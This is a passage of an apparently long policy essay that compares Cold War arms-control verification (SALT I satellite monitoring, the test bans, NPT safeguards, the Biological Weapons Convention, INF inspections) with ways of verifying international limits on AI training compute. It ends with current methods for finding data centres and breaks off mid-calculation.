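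In 1977 the Carter administration proposed a much wider set of limits for SALT II. Perry examined which of these and related proposals satellites could check.

| Limit | Could satellites check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Total launchers, new silos, ICBM flight tests | Yes |
| Ban on all land-mobile ICBMs | Possibly |
| Cap on the number of land-mobile ICBMs | Unlikely |
| Number of warheads inside a missile | No |
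| Use of the Soviet Backfire bomber for long-range attack | No |
| Range of a cruise missile | No, and neither could any feasible inspection |

A total ban on mobile missiles would be easier to check than a cap because one photograph could prove a violation, while a monitor enforcing a cap would have to find nearly all the missiles. For cruise missiles, Perry thought a ban might work if both sides took the absence of tests and training as evidence of compliance. A limit on range would not work, because an extra 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage could hold enough fuel to change the range greatly. Waiting for better inspection technology would not have helped with that limit.

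The NRO was planning four launches a year each of HEXAGON and of GAMBIT, a satellite that took close-up photographs. It estimated that checking a SALT agreement would, in the worst case, require six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for the HEXAGONs and $48 million for the GAMBITs. The additional HEXAGON launches would mostly be for searching built-up areas, twice every six months, for ABM launchers that could be moved by road. A 1972 study found that, at the existing launch rate, checking the treaty might displace photographs of other targets.

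The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving ordinary air-defence missiles the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, a rule that was hard to check by any method. Some American defence technologists worried that the Soviet Union would secretly upgrade its SA-5, a missile designed to hit aircraft. The United States announced that it would treat certain tests as evidence of a violation, such as firing an air-defence missile at an incoming warhead or launching an ABM from an air-defence launcher. Photographs could not reveal the hidden purpose of an SA-5 battery, but intelligence services had some chance of observing a test. General Lew Allen, who ran the NRO's satellite projects on the West Coast, wrote that the announcement obliged his agency to supply the necessary intelligence. He also warned that Moscow could run such a programme secretly, without emitting the radio signals that American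 listeners normally intercepted.

### The warheads left out

The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. During the talks, the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. According to Perry, Washington refused to include MIRVs because national technical means could not verify compliance. A missile with one warhead looks much the same from above as a missile with several, and Perry called the ability to tell them apart "nonexistent".

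Another possibility was to ban MIRV flight tests, in which a missile releases several objects in space. But American spy satellites also released several objects. CORONA and GAMBIT each returned their film in two capsules, and HEXAGON would have four. In October 1969 Allen, then a colonel, reported that the NRO had tried and failed to define a ban that would cover MIRV tests but not its satellites. A film capsule could resemble a warhead in weight, drag, propulsion and timing. The Space Review also cites a memo from Captain John Meceda, an Air Force officer at the NRO, who thought a test ban would be one-sided because Congress would never fund secret American tests and Moscow faced no such obstacle.

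Verification was probably not the only reason SALT I did not limit MIRVs. The United States was ahead in MIRVs, which gave it more warheads than the Soviet Union on fewer launchers, so it had the usual reason for a leader to refuse a limit. Inspection was still an option when the two governments discussed a MIRV ban in 1968, but Perry doubted that the Americans would have accepted Soviet inspectors going from silo to silo, opening nose cones and studying the fittings.

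The omission weakened the freeze almost immediately. By the mid-1970s the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 of its 1,054 silos. That raised the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding a silo. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. American officials already saw those missiles as a possible threat to their silos, so the lead that Washington had protected in 1972 became a problem for it within a few years. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. By then each side had to guess which of the other's missiles carried them. According to 1975 press reports that Perry cites, Moscow partly remedied this by agreeing to leave special MIRV-handling equipment beside the silos concerned,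 where satellites could see it.

A test ban might have worked better if the parties had agreed on one before MIRVs entered service. Herbert Scoville, a former arms control official, told a Senate committee in April 1970 that no country would replace reliable missiles with partly tested ones and risk starting a nuclear war with them. Perry called this a slight exaggeration, since both superpowers had deployed missiles without full testing, but he agreed that satellites could monitor ICBM tests. Satellites could not see a finished warhead inside its nose cone, so the chance to set a checkable limit on MIRVs may have ended when the missiles went into their silos, and better satellites would not have restored it.

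### What years of use did to monitoring

Monitoring improved partly because analysts could compare new photographs with years of earlier ones. In 1966 the NRO was ordered to concentrate on Soviet missile defences. By the end of the decade it had enough evidence to conclude that Moscow was not close to deploying an effective system, which made it easier for Washington to negotiate. The talks also produced information. In June 1970 a Soviet official confirmed the CIA's long-held view that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would mean replacing almost all its components. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official at the talks, thought this largely settled the question, although some in the military still worried about the SA-5.

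Using the satellites also taught the Soviet side what American cameras could do. During the negotiations, American officials described Soviet activities in such detail that they partly revealed how good American satellites were. Soviet trackers eventually learned to tell GAMBIT from HEXAGON by their orbits. From 1975, crews hid some equipment from GAMBIT but left it uncovered when HEXAGON passed over. The NRO once swapped the orbits, and GAMBIT photographed things that Soviet crews had been hiding from it. According to Perry, Soviet concealment and deception spread between 1973 and 1976, after Moscow had promised not to impede verification. The agreements exempted existing practices, so it was hard to say how much of this broke them.

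Old photographs were useful only if analysts could interpret them. American satellites had photographed a set of underground Soviet grain stores for several years before emigrants told the United States what they were. Analysts had either misread the pictures or not noticed them. The stores were harmless, but Perry worried that weapons could go unnoticed in the same way, especially in the large light-industry buildings common in the Soviet Union. He also noted that cloud covered the country about 60 percent of the time and that the satellites could not photograph at night. For a total of 60 to 90 days a year, in short gaps, neither GAMBIT nor HEXAGON was in orbit.

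These satellites were designed to find targets and study weapons, not to verify treaties, and the arms control agency had no effective voice in choosing them. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed a separate, publicly acknowledged satellite for verification, so that accusations of cheating would not depend on secret photographs. The government turned him down. It still wanted to assure Congress that the agreements were verifiable, but its best evidence came from satellites whose existence it would not admit. If it accused Moscow of cheating, it might have to reveal what its cameras could see.

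Article XII gave the satellites new legal protection. In 1960 a Soviet legal writer had called spying from space unlawful, and Soviet diplomats later tried to have the United Nations ban it. Harris thought the protection was weak because the article's reference to international law left Moscow free to argue that a particularly sharp camera was an instrument of espionage, and because the treaty protected satellites only while they checked compliance with it. Neither side had promised not to conceal weapons that the treaty did not limit.

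Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, valued the protection more highly. Writing during the Senate's 2010 debate on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, he listed the later agreements that repeated the promise not to interfere with satellites, from a 1974 test-ban treaty to New START itself. If Harris was right about the wording, broader limits would also have broadened the protection, because the ban on concealment would have covered more of the other side's activity. By that reasoning, a narrow first agreement on AI would protect only a narrow view of the other side's data centres.

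### The disputes

American critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating on SALT I almost from the start, and many of the early disputes were about wording. The Interim Agreement barred new silos, but in 1973 satellite images showed what looked like silos under construction. Moscow said they were launch-control centres. The United States kept watching the sites and later accepted the explanation because the finished sites matched it.

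In another case, the Soviet Union replaced its SS-11 missile with the much larger SS-19. The new silos stayed within the permitted growth of 15 percent. The United States had declared unilaterally that it would regard an increase of 30 percent or more in the missile's volume as a breach, but Moscow had never agreed to that and ignored it. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that the replacement was "a violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and that he was not sure this bound the Soviets. The United States had measured the silos well enough by satellite, but its negotiators had failed to get a binding limit on the missile. Perry thought Washington learned from the episode how literally Moscow read its agreements.

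Other complaints ended with a change in behaviour. The United States asked the Standing Consultative Commission about an SA-5 radar that seemed to have tracked ballistic missiles during tests, and the tests soon stopped. In 1976 Moscow admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers to make room for new submarine tubes, and finished the work within months. The Soviet side objected to the shelters that American crews had put up over Minuteman silos during construction, which hid the work from Soviet satellites, and the United States eventually made them smaller. Neither side had to allow an inspector onto its territory in any of these cases.

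The commission was much less successful with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation of the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Members of the US Congress visited the unfinished building in 1987, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to take down the radar, which had never come into operation.

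Critics took the Krasnoyarsk radar as confirmation that monitoring was not enough. It supports part of the Heritage Foundation's case, that the risk of detection did not deter Moscow, because Soviet leaders approved a building that American satellites were almost certain to find. The satellites did find it before it was finished, since a radar of that size takes years to build. Washington then protested for six years but stayed in the treaty. Better satellites would have shown the radar in more detail without settling how to respond, so the episode fits Fred Iklé's worry about weak responses to violations better than it fits a worry about weak detection.

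Krepon defended agreements of this kind by comparing them with having no treaty. Without one, he wrote, there would be no inspections and no renewed promise not to interfere with satellites, so complaints about the need for better verification would "ring hollow". His essay is about New START and doesn't address the charge that Moscow cheated under SALT, but the same comparison applies there too. Without the 1972 agreements, the United States would still have photographed Soviet missile bases, but Moscow could have built as many silos as it liked, and officials would have had no commission in which to ask about them.

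### A precedent for both sides

Advocates of waiting can point out that Washington in effect waited until satellites could do most of the work it had wanted inspectors to do. Perry observed that the parties judged the 1972 measures adequate largely from experience in the late 1960s, and applied them to weapons of the mid-1960s. The United States had counted Soviet launchers for more than a decade before it agreed to limit them, and it refused to limit anything it could not count, such as MIRVs. If AI limits followed this pattern, governments would spend years learning to count chips and training runs before signing an agreement.

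The same record also supports the case for setting limits now. The satellites were mature as instruments of intelligence, but nobody had used them to enforce a limit on missile launchers. Negotiators wrote limits that the satellites could check, expecting the technology to improve, and it did. They also accepted that it would miss things, kept the agreement short, and made a legal promise to protect the means of checking. Governments considering AI limits today also have tools intended for other purposes, including satellites, export records and spies. How much these can reveal about data centres is a separate, more technical question.

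Perry's secret study contains the strongest warning against relying on the precedent. He judged that satellites could adequately verify the 1972 limits if Moscow did not interfere with them or increase its concealment, but he reported that concealment was already increasing. He treated warning of a breakout, meaning a secret build-up large enough to upset the strategic balance, as a separate question, and concluded that no existing or foreseeable satellite could guarantee it. Most of the preparations could take place under a roof. Perry thought any weapon was a candidate for a breakout if the Soviet Union could prepare it secretly for as long as it needed and then deploy it within nine months.

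By that measure, AI is closer to the weapons Perry feared than to those SALT I limited. A large training run might take about four months and happens entirely inside a building. The building, with its power supply, is more like a silo because it takes longer to construct and is visible from above. SALT I therefore offers some support for limiting very large data centres or training runs, but little for limiting what researchers do inside the data centres.

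The MIRV problem could also arise with limits on AI. SALT I froze the number of launchers while engineers increased what each one could deliver. If a treaty capped the number of operations in a training run, better algorithms would make each operation more productive, so the cap would become weaker every year even if everyone obeyed it and monitors could measure every run exactly. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty foresaw a similar problem and agreed that if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them. That gave the parties a way to adapt the treaty, but no guarantee that they would agree. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted the provision to allow tests of new space-based defences, and the resulting dispute lasted for years.

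The Interim Agreement's short term did not keep it from becoming outdated either. The parties meant to replace it within five years with a treaty that covered MIRVs. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. The United States kept observing the old launcher limits after they expired because the alternative was no limits. An interim agreement on AI could also last longer than its parties intend, so a first compute threshold needs a schedule for lowering it that does not require a second agreement.

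## Whether verification came first in other arms agreements

The United States could count Soviet missile launchers by satellite before SALT I limited them, but not every agreement followed that order. The table shows when the means of checking compliance became available for eight weapons limits. A limit counts as in effect once governments began to observe it, even if they had not yet ratified the treaty.

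| Limit | In effect from | When the means of checking arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests | 1958 | Never (it collapsed in 1961) |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Before |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Before for declared sites, from the 1990s for secret ones |
| SALT I | 1972 | Before |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Never, apart from annual self-reports since 1987 |
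| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1976 | Before in rough form, 1988–90 in better form |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Alongside |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not in force | Partly before signing, the rest since |

Verification was ready from the start in only two cases, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT I agreements. Negotiators had left out what they could not verify, namely underground tests from the first and MIRVs from the second.

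### Seven inspections or three

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history built on declassified documents, they concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

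In August 1958, the day after Western and Soviet experts finished a study of how to detect nuclear tests, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through final tests that autumn and then stopped, without any agreed means of checking on one another. The moratorium lasted almost three years. Khrushchev openly ended it in September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had been easy to start, but either side could end it overnight.

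Meanwhile the negotiators were trying to agree on a permanent ban. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors. In the early 1960s it usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 tremors a year. It later thought eight to ten inspections would be enough, then cut its demand to seven, in February 1963 according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev would accept two or three. Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five, but the Soviets did not raise their offer.

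If inspectors had picked at random from 100 tremors, seven visits would have had a 7% chance of finding a single secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. With ten secret tests among the tremors, the chances of finding at least one would have been 53% and 27%. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first. Even so, either number of visits would have offered some protection against a series of tests but little against a single one. How much protection was enough was a political choice, as Gallagher argues about verification standards generally. Khrushchev also had a reason to resist inspections that was unrelated to testing. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

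An earlier compromise had nearly succeeded. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed in outline on a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which a temporary moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed. Under the proposal, both sides could have checked compliance with the treaty's ban but not with the moratorium.

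In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that this removed the need for inspections, and that the final talks took only 12 days. *Towards a Test Ban*, a Harvard Crimson report from that March, says the American government believed it could detect tests in the air and the oceans from outside Soviet borders. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout from them. A later American government study tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths. But underground testing became routine, and the arms race continued.

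Countries did not sign a full ban on nuclear tests until 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva. Detection was therefore probably not the main obstacle for most of those 33 years.

### A limit that both sides kept but could barely measure

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Like a compute threshold, it allowed an activity up to a stated size. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces sixteen years of argument over the treaty. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger,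 raised it to 150 at the defence secretary's insistence. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so the highest was probably chosen more to protect the American weapons programme than to make verification possible.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit on underground nuclear tests did not take effect until 1976, because negotiators first wanted to finish a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for mining and engineering. In the meantime, American laboratories tested new warheads at two to seven times the coming limit and assumed that Soviet laboratories were doing the same. An AI agreement with a distant starting date would give developers a similar reason to rush their largest training runs.

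Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for more than a decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each separately announced in 1976 that it would keep to 150 kilotons in the meantime. The United States could check this only roughly, because its seismic estimates from outside the Soviet Union were accurate to within a factor of two. A 150-kiloton test would normally measure between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was adequate because they expected to detect repeated Soviet tests above the limit and thought a single undetected test would be of little value.

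American monitors soon raised false alarms. Their formulas for estimating the size of an explosion were based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs seismic waves, so they overstated explosions in places where the waves travel more easily. The formulas had put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the government's scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed to be lowered, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. From 1981 Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations, although the measurements were consistent with Soviet tests at or below the limit.

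The treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two tests at each distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which several senators opposed because they doubted the measurements. The data arrived in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, so waiting for better verification had delayed the exchange that would have improved it.

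By then the two governments were planning to measure each other's explosions directly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. Soviet officials had objected that this would let Americans spy on their test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the Soviets dropped the objection in December 1987, the month the two countries signed the INF Treaty. The Joint Verification Experiment followed in August and September 1988, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

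In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American bomb's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument American officials had called unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency said was the planned yield. The difference was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, so it did not discredit the method, but it gave no sign that a cable beside the bomb was more accurate than a well-calibrated station far away.

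The two countries ratified the treaty in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the experiment. Van der Vink and Paine are more critical. They point out that CORRTEX works only when the testing state allows a cable beside the bomb, so it could never detect a secret test or help enforce a full ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that people in government who wanted to slow down further limits saw these shortcomings as "virtues". Paine was a party to the dispute, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued the American government for Soviet test data. But the official's account does not depend on Paine's views, and it is direct evidence that some people who demanded better verification did not want it to succeed.

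### Twenty years of trials before a treaty

Scientists had been preparing for a full ban all this time. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. The group held its 32nd session in summer 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), but formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban did not begin until 1994. It also ran trials, which Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, treats as part of the conceptual development of the treaty's verification system.

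When the negotiations opened, governments instructed the diplomats to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute's copy of the mandate. The diplomats finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in about two years, after their predecessors had tried for several years and failed. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, judged seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four detection technologies and gave the group much of the credit. The other three detected radioactive particles, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air.

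The early work did not bring the treaty into force. The United States signed first, in September 1996, but its Senate refused to ratify in 1999 (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*). Several other countries whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified either. The monitoring system has been growing anyway, because states can host sensors without a treaty in force. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the network, planned to have 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and that countries which signed are considered to have complied.

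The group is an encouraging example for those who would wait, since its trials gave diplomats a system they could adopt quickly. But the work took twenty years, and some countries still refuse to join even though the system is mature. Daley draws the more limited lesson that joint technical testing can go ahead before governments are ready to make an agreement.

### Nuclear inspectors and the sites they did not visit

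The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 obliges nearly all states to forgo nuclear weapons and to accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are older than the treaty, and Baker traces their expansion during the 1960s from research reactors to all of a state's declared nuclear sites. Early on, governments would not have tolerated even short-notice inspections.

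IAEA inspectors compare a site's records with the uranium and plutonium they find there. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could become a weapon. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from an inspected site. But the original agreements gave the IAEA very little power to look for sites that a state had not declared. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could build a whole nuclear industry by themselves. They also considered wider access politically impossible and knew of no good way to search.

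After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that it had come close to making nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA then began to use powers it had always had but never used, such as collecting samples to test for traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors ask for access almost anywhere in a country at short notice. Changes that the agency's members could adopt by majority vote spread quickly, but those that each country had to ratify took years longer, and many countries still have no Additional Protocol.

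Starting with partial checks therefore put most of the world under inspection two decades before anyone had a system for finding secret plants. It also gave some governments a false sense of security. According to Baker, the gap seems to have emboldened several states to build secret plants. The stronger system has had little testing, since he finds almost no known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons while an Additional Protocol applied to it. In 2021, the agency still had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement were free of undeclared activity.

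### One ban without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 without any formal verification. It has 187 parties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people and came to light after a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. The programme began in 1973, after the convention opened for signature but before it took effect, so inspectors arriving in 1975 would have had to find an existing programme.

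The parties have since tried to add checks, introducing annual self-reports in 1987 and setting up a group of experts in 1991 to identify possible verification measures. In 2001 the United States rejected the protocol that came out of these efforts, which left the convention with almost no checks. Its ambassador objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts" in facilities it did not have to declare, and Wasil and colleagues add that Washington was also worried about companies' proprietary information. The Soviet programme was a much larger scandal than Iraq's and came to light at about the same time, but it did not lead to inspections. The convention's half-century is the best evidence against the assumption, often made by advocates of early limits, that verification will follow once a limit exists.

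The INF Treaty was the first to put American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites. The two superpowers had agreed in 1976 to allow on-site observers at large peaceful nuclear explosions, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records, but that treaty was not ratified until 1990. The INF inspectors mostly counted and measured items at declared sites, and satellites and spies had to find any secret ones. The United States set up the agency that trained its inspectors in 1988, after the two governments had signed the treaty in December 1987.

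A total ban was also easier to verify, because a state would have to fly the missiles at forbidden ranges to maintain or improve them, and the other side's sensors could detect those flights. The INF inspections also made larger ones acceptable, and START I extended them to long-range missiles. But the INF inspections ended after thirteen years, while the ban had no end date. When the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, 26 years after the treaty took effect, it had to rely on its own intelligence alone. Baker tentatively judges that this was adequate. Similarly, Russia stopped New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

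### What AI researchers concluded

Wasil and colleagues conclude from five cases, including the START treaties and the ban on chemical weapons, that verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement. They contrast the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate, which have strong powers, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The contrast is weaker evidence about detection, because an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme. But the IAEA could send inspectors to confirm the report, which the convention's members could not do. The inspectors' findings led to United Nations sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. In Iklé's terms, the inspectors made it harder for a violator to shrug off the accusation.

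Strong inspection powers were not enough on their own, either. The chemical weapons inspectorate can demand access to a suspect site at twelve hours' notice, but Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Wasil and colleagues examined how well agreements worked but did not sort them by whether verification came first, so their finding that verification is essential is compatible with adding it later.

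Baker, who did his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, believes states need to catch violators "quickly and reliably", but he also finds that every one of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. For AI, he recommends that engineers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price, while governments set up a limited verification system with powers they can easily expand. He expects that, with both in place, the main foreseeable problems of checking very large training runs would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control.

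That is encouraging for people who want to start now, but it only partly supports doing so, because Baker's optimism depends on chip technology that was still being researched when he wrote. He also thinks governments are likely to accept less costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority, although he expects that could change as the risks become more pressing. His most useful advice is to write the first agreement so that the parties can add new instruments and procedures by a vote, without asking every legislature again.

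### Why eight cases cannot prove a rule

Baker's pattern, in which strong verification systems follow weak ones, would be likely even if the weak systems did not lead to the strong ones. Suppose that each of his three kinds of agreement (nonproliferation, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans) had gone through three verification systems in random order. The strongest would come after a weaker one two times in three, and in all three kinds at once about 30% of the time. Instruments also improve over the years, which makes the pattern more likely. Better evidence for his view comes from negotiators he cites, who held back because they thought states would not accept stricter safeguards until they had experience with milder ones.

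The cases are not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union took part in all of them, often with the same officials and satellites, and each agreement changed what they would accept in the next. START I's inspections would have been much less likely without the INF Treaty, so the two do not count as separate successes.

The table's worst flaw is that it leaves out the treaties that nobody signed. If governments refuse limits they cannot check, most signed agreements will have good verification, and it will look as though verification makes agreements last. The talks of 1958–63 are one well-documented failure. Nobody knows how many other limits never reached negotiation, or how many of those failed over verification and how many because one side preferred to race. Governments also choose which limits to accept without checks. The US government doubted that biological weapons were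 useful, and the 150-kiloton threshold hardly constrained its nuclear programme.

The 1958 moratorium, the threshold test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention show that states sometimes accept limits before they can verify compliance well, which is enough to refute the claim that they never do. But all three either required the parties to give up little or were easy to abandon, so they are a poor guide to a limit that would require a major sacrifice from a leading AI power. The closest example of such a sacrifice is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Japan gave up the option of nuclear weapons while inspectors could visit only declared sites. However, those countries gave up weapons they did not yet have, and the five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them.

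## What can be detected now without new technology

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Five can be used without the suspected country's permission, three require it to admit inspectors, and two require chips with built-in reporting. Wasil and colleagues call the first five "national technical means", a Cold War term that they extend beyond satellites to include informants, customs data and bank records.

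| Method | What it requires | What it could reveal | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and aircraft | No consent | Large data centres and chip factories | Buried or disguised sites |
| Informants | No consent | Any violation they know about | Small, secretive teams |
| Energy monitoring | No consent, but access to grid data | Large, steady electrical loads | Loads that resemble other industry |
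| Customs data | No consent | Imports of chips and parts | Chips made at home |
| Financial records | No consent | Large hardware purchases | Front companies |
| Data centre inspections | Consent | Number and type of chips | Undeclared hardware, false logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Consent | How many chips a plant can make | Undeclared plants |
| Inspections of AI developers | Consent | Code, records, what staff know | Work done in another organisation |
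| Chip location tracking | New rules for chips | Where chips are | Tampering |
| Reports from chips | New rules for chips | Forbidden uses | Tampering |

Eight of the ten methods rely on existing technology, but some of the eight would reveal less than the table suggests. Inspectors can count chips today, but Wasil and colleagues think they would probably need chips that keep activity logs to learn what those chips have trained. The list was compiled from published research and informal interviews with experts, so it identifies methods that might work but doesn't measure how often they do.

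*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can get before each enforcement method fails. It divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, steering new chips into those facilities, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Governments can track new chips because only a few firms make them, and inspectors who cannot tell what a monitored site is doing can have it switched off. But a small undeclared site looks like an ordinary building. The paper does not consider how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is where rivals would have the most trouble.

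### Finding and measuring large data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute locates AI data centres from public sources. Its analysts start with news reports, company statements and building permits, then buy satellite images. They look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the chips inside can draw, then convert that power into computing capacity by working out which chips the owner probably had at the time. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

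In theory, the cooling estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. So far they have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could obtain, and Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the analysts adjusted the model to fit those reference values, so it may do worse on new sites. The estimates also depend on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

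The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. Analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because satellite pictures showed the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of power for computing equipment and a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The analysts also saw that one of the three zones lacked the cooling that AI chips need. However, nobody was hiding the site, and construction began with an official ceremony.

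In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened since 2024, mostly in the United States, and some smaller sites never appear in the news. But a government that wanted to hide a site could suppress the permits and press reports that often lead analysts to the right county.

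The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite pictures are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because recent pictures are harder to obtain than old ones and a finished site changes little. The pictures can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed that Elon Musk's company xAI had 35 gas turbines at its data centre, though it had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. An estimate based on cooling put the same site's power at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

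Governments have sharper satellites and more analysts than Epoch AI, and commercial services are growing. SynMax advertises weekly pictures of 886 data-centre campuses in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting*, and SatVu promises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* to confirm from a building's heat that it is operating. Both claims come from companies selling a product. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate visible-light and infrared satellites as ready for this work within a year, but think satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

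### How large a forbidden run would be

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^27 FLOP, and a violator wants to finish one in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about a fifth of the H100's peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic common in training. The number of chips is then

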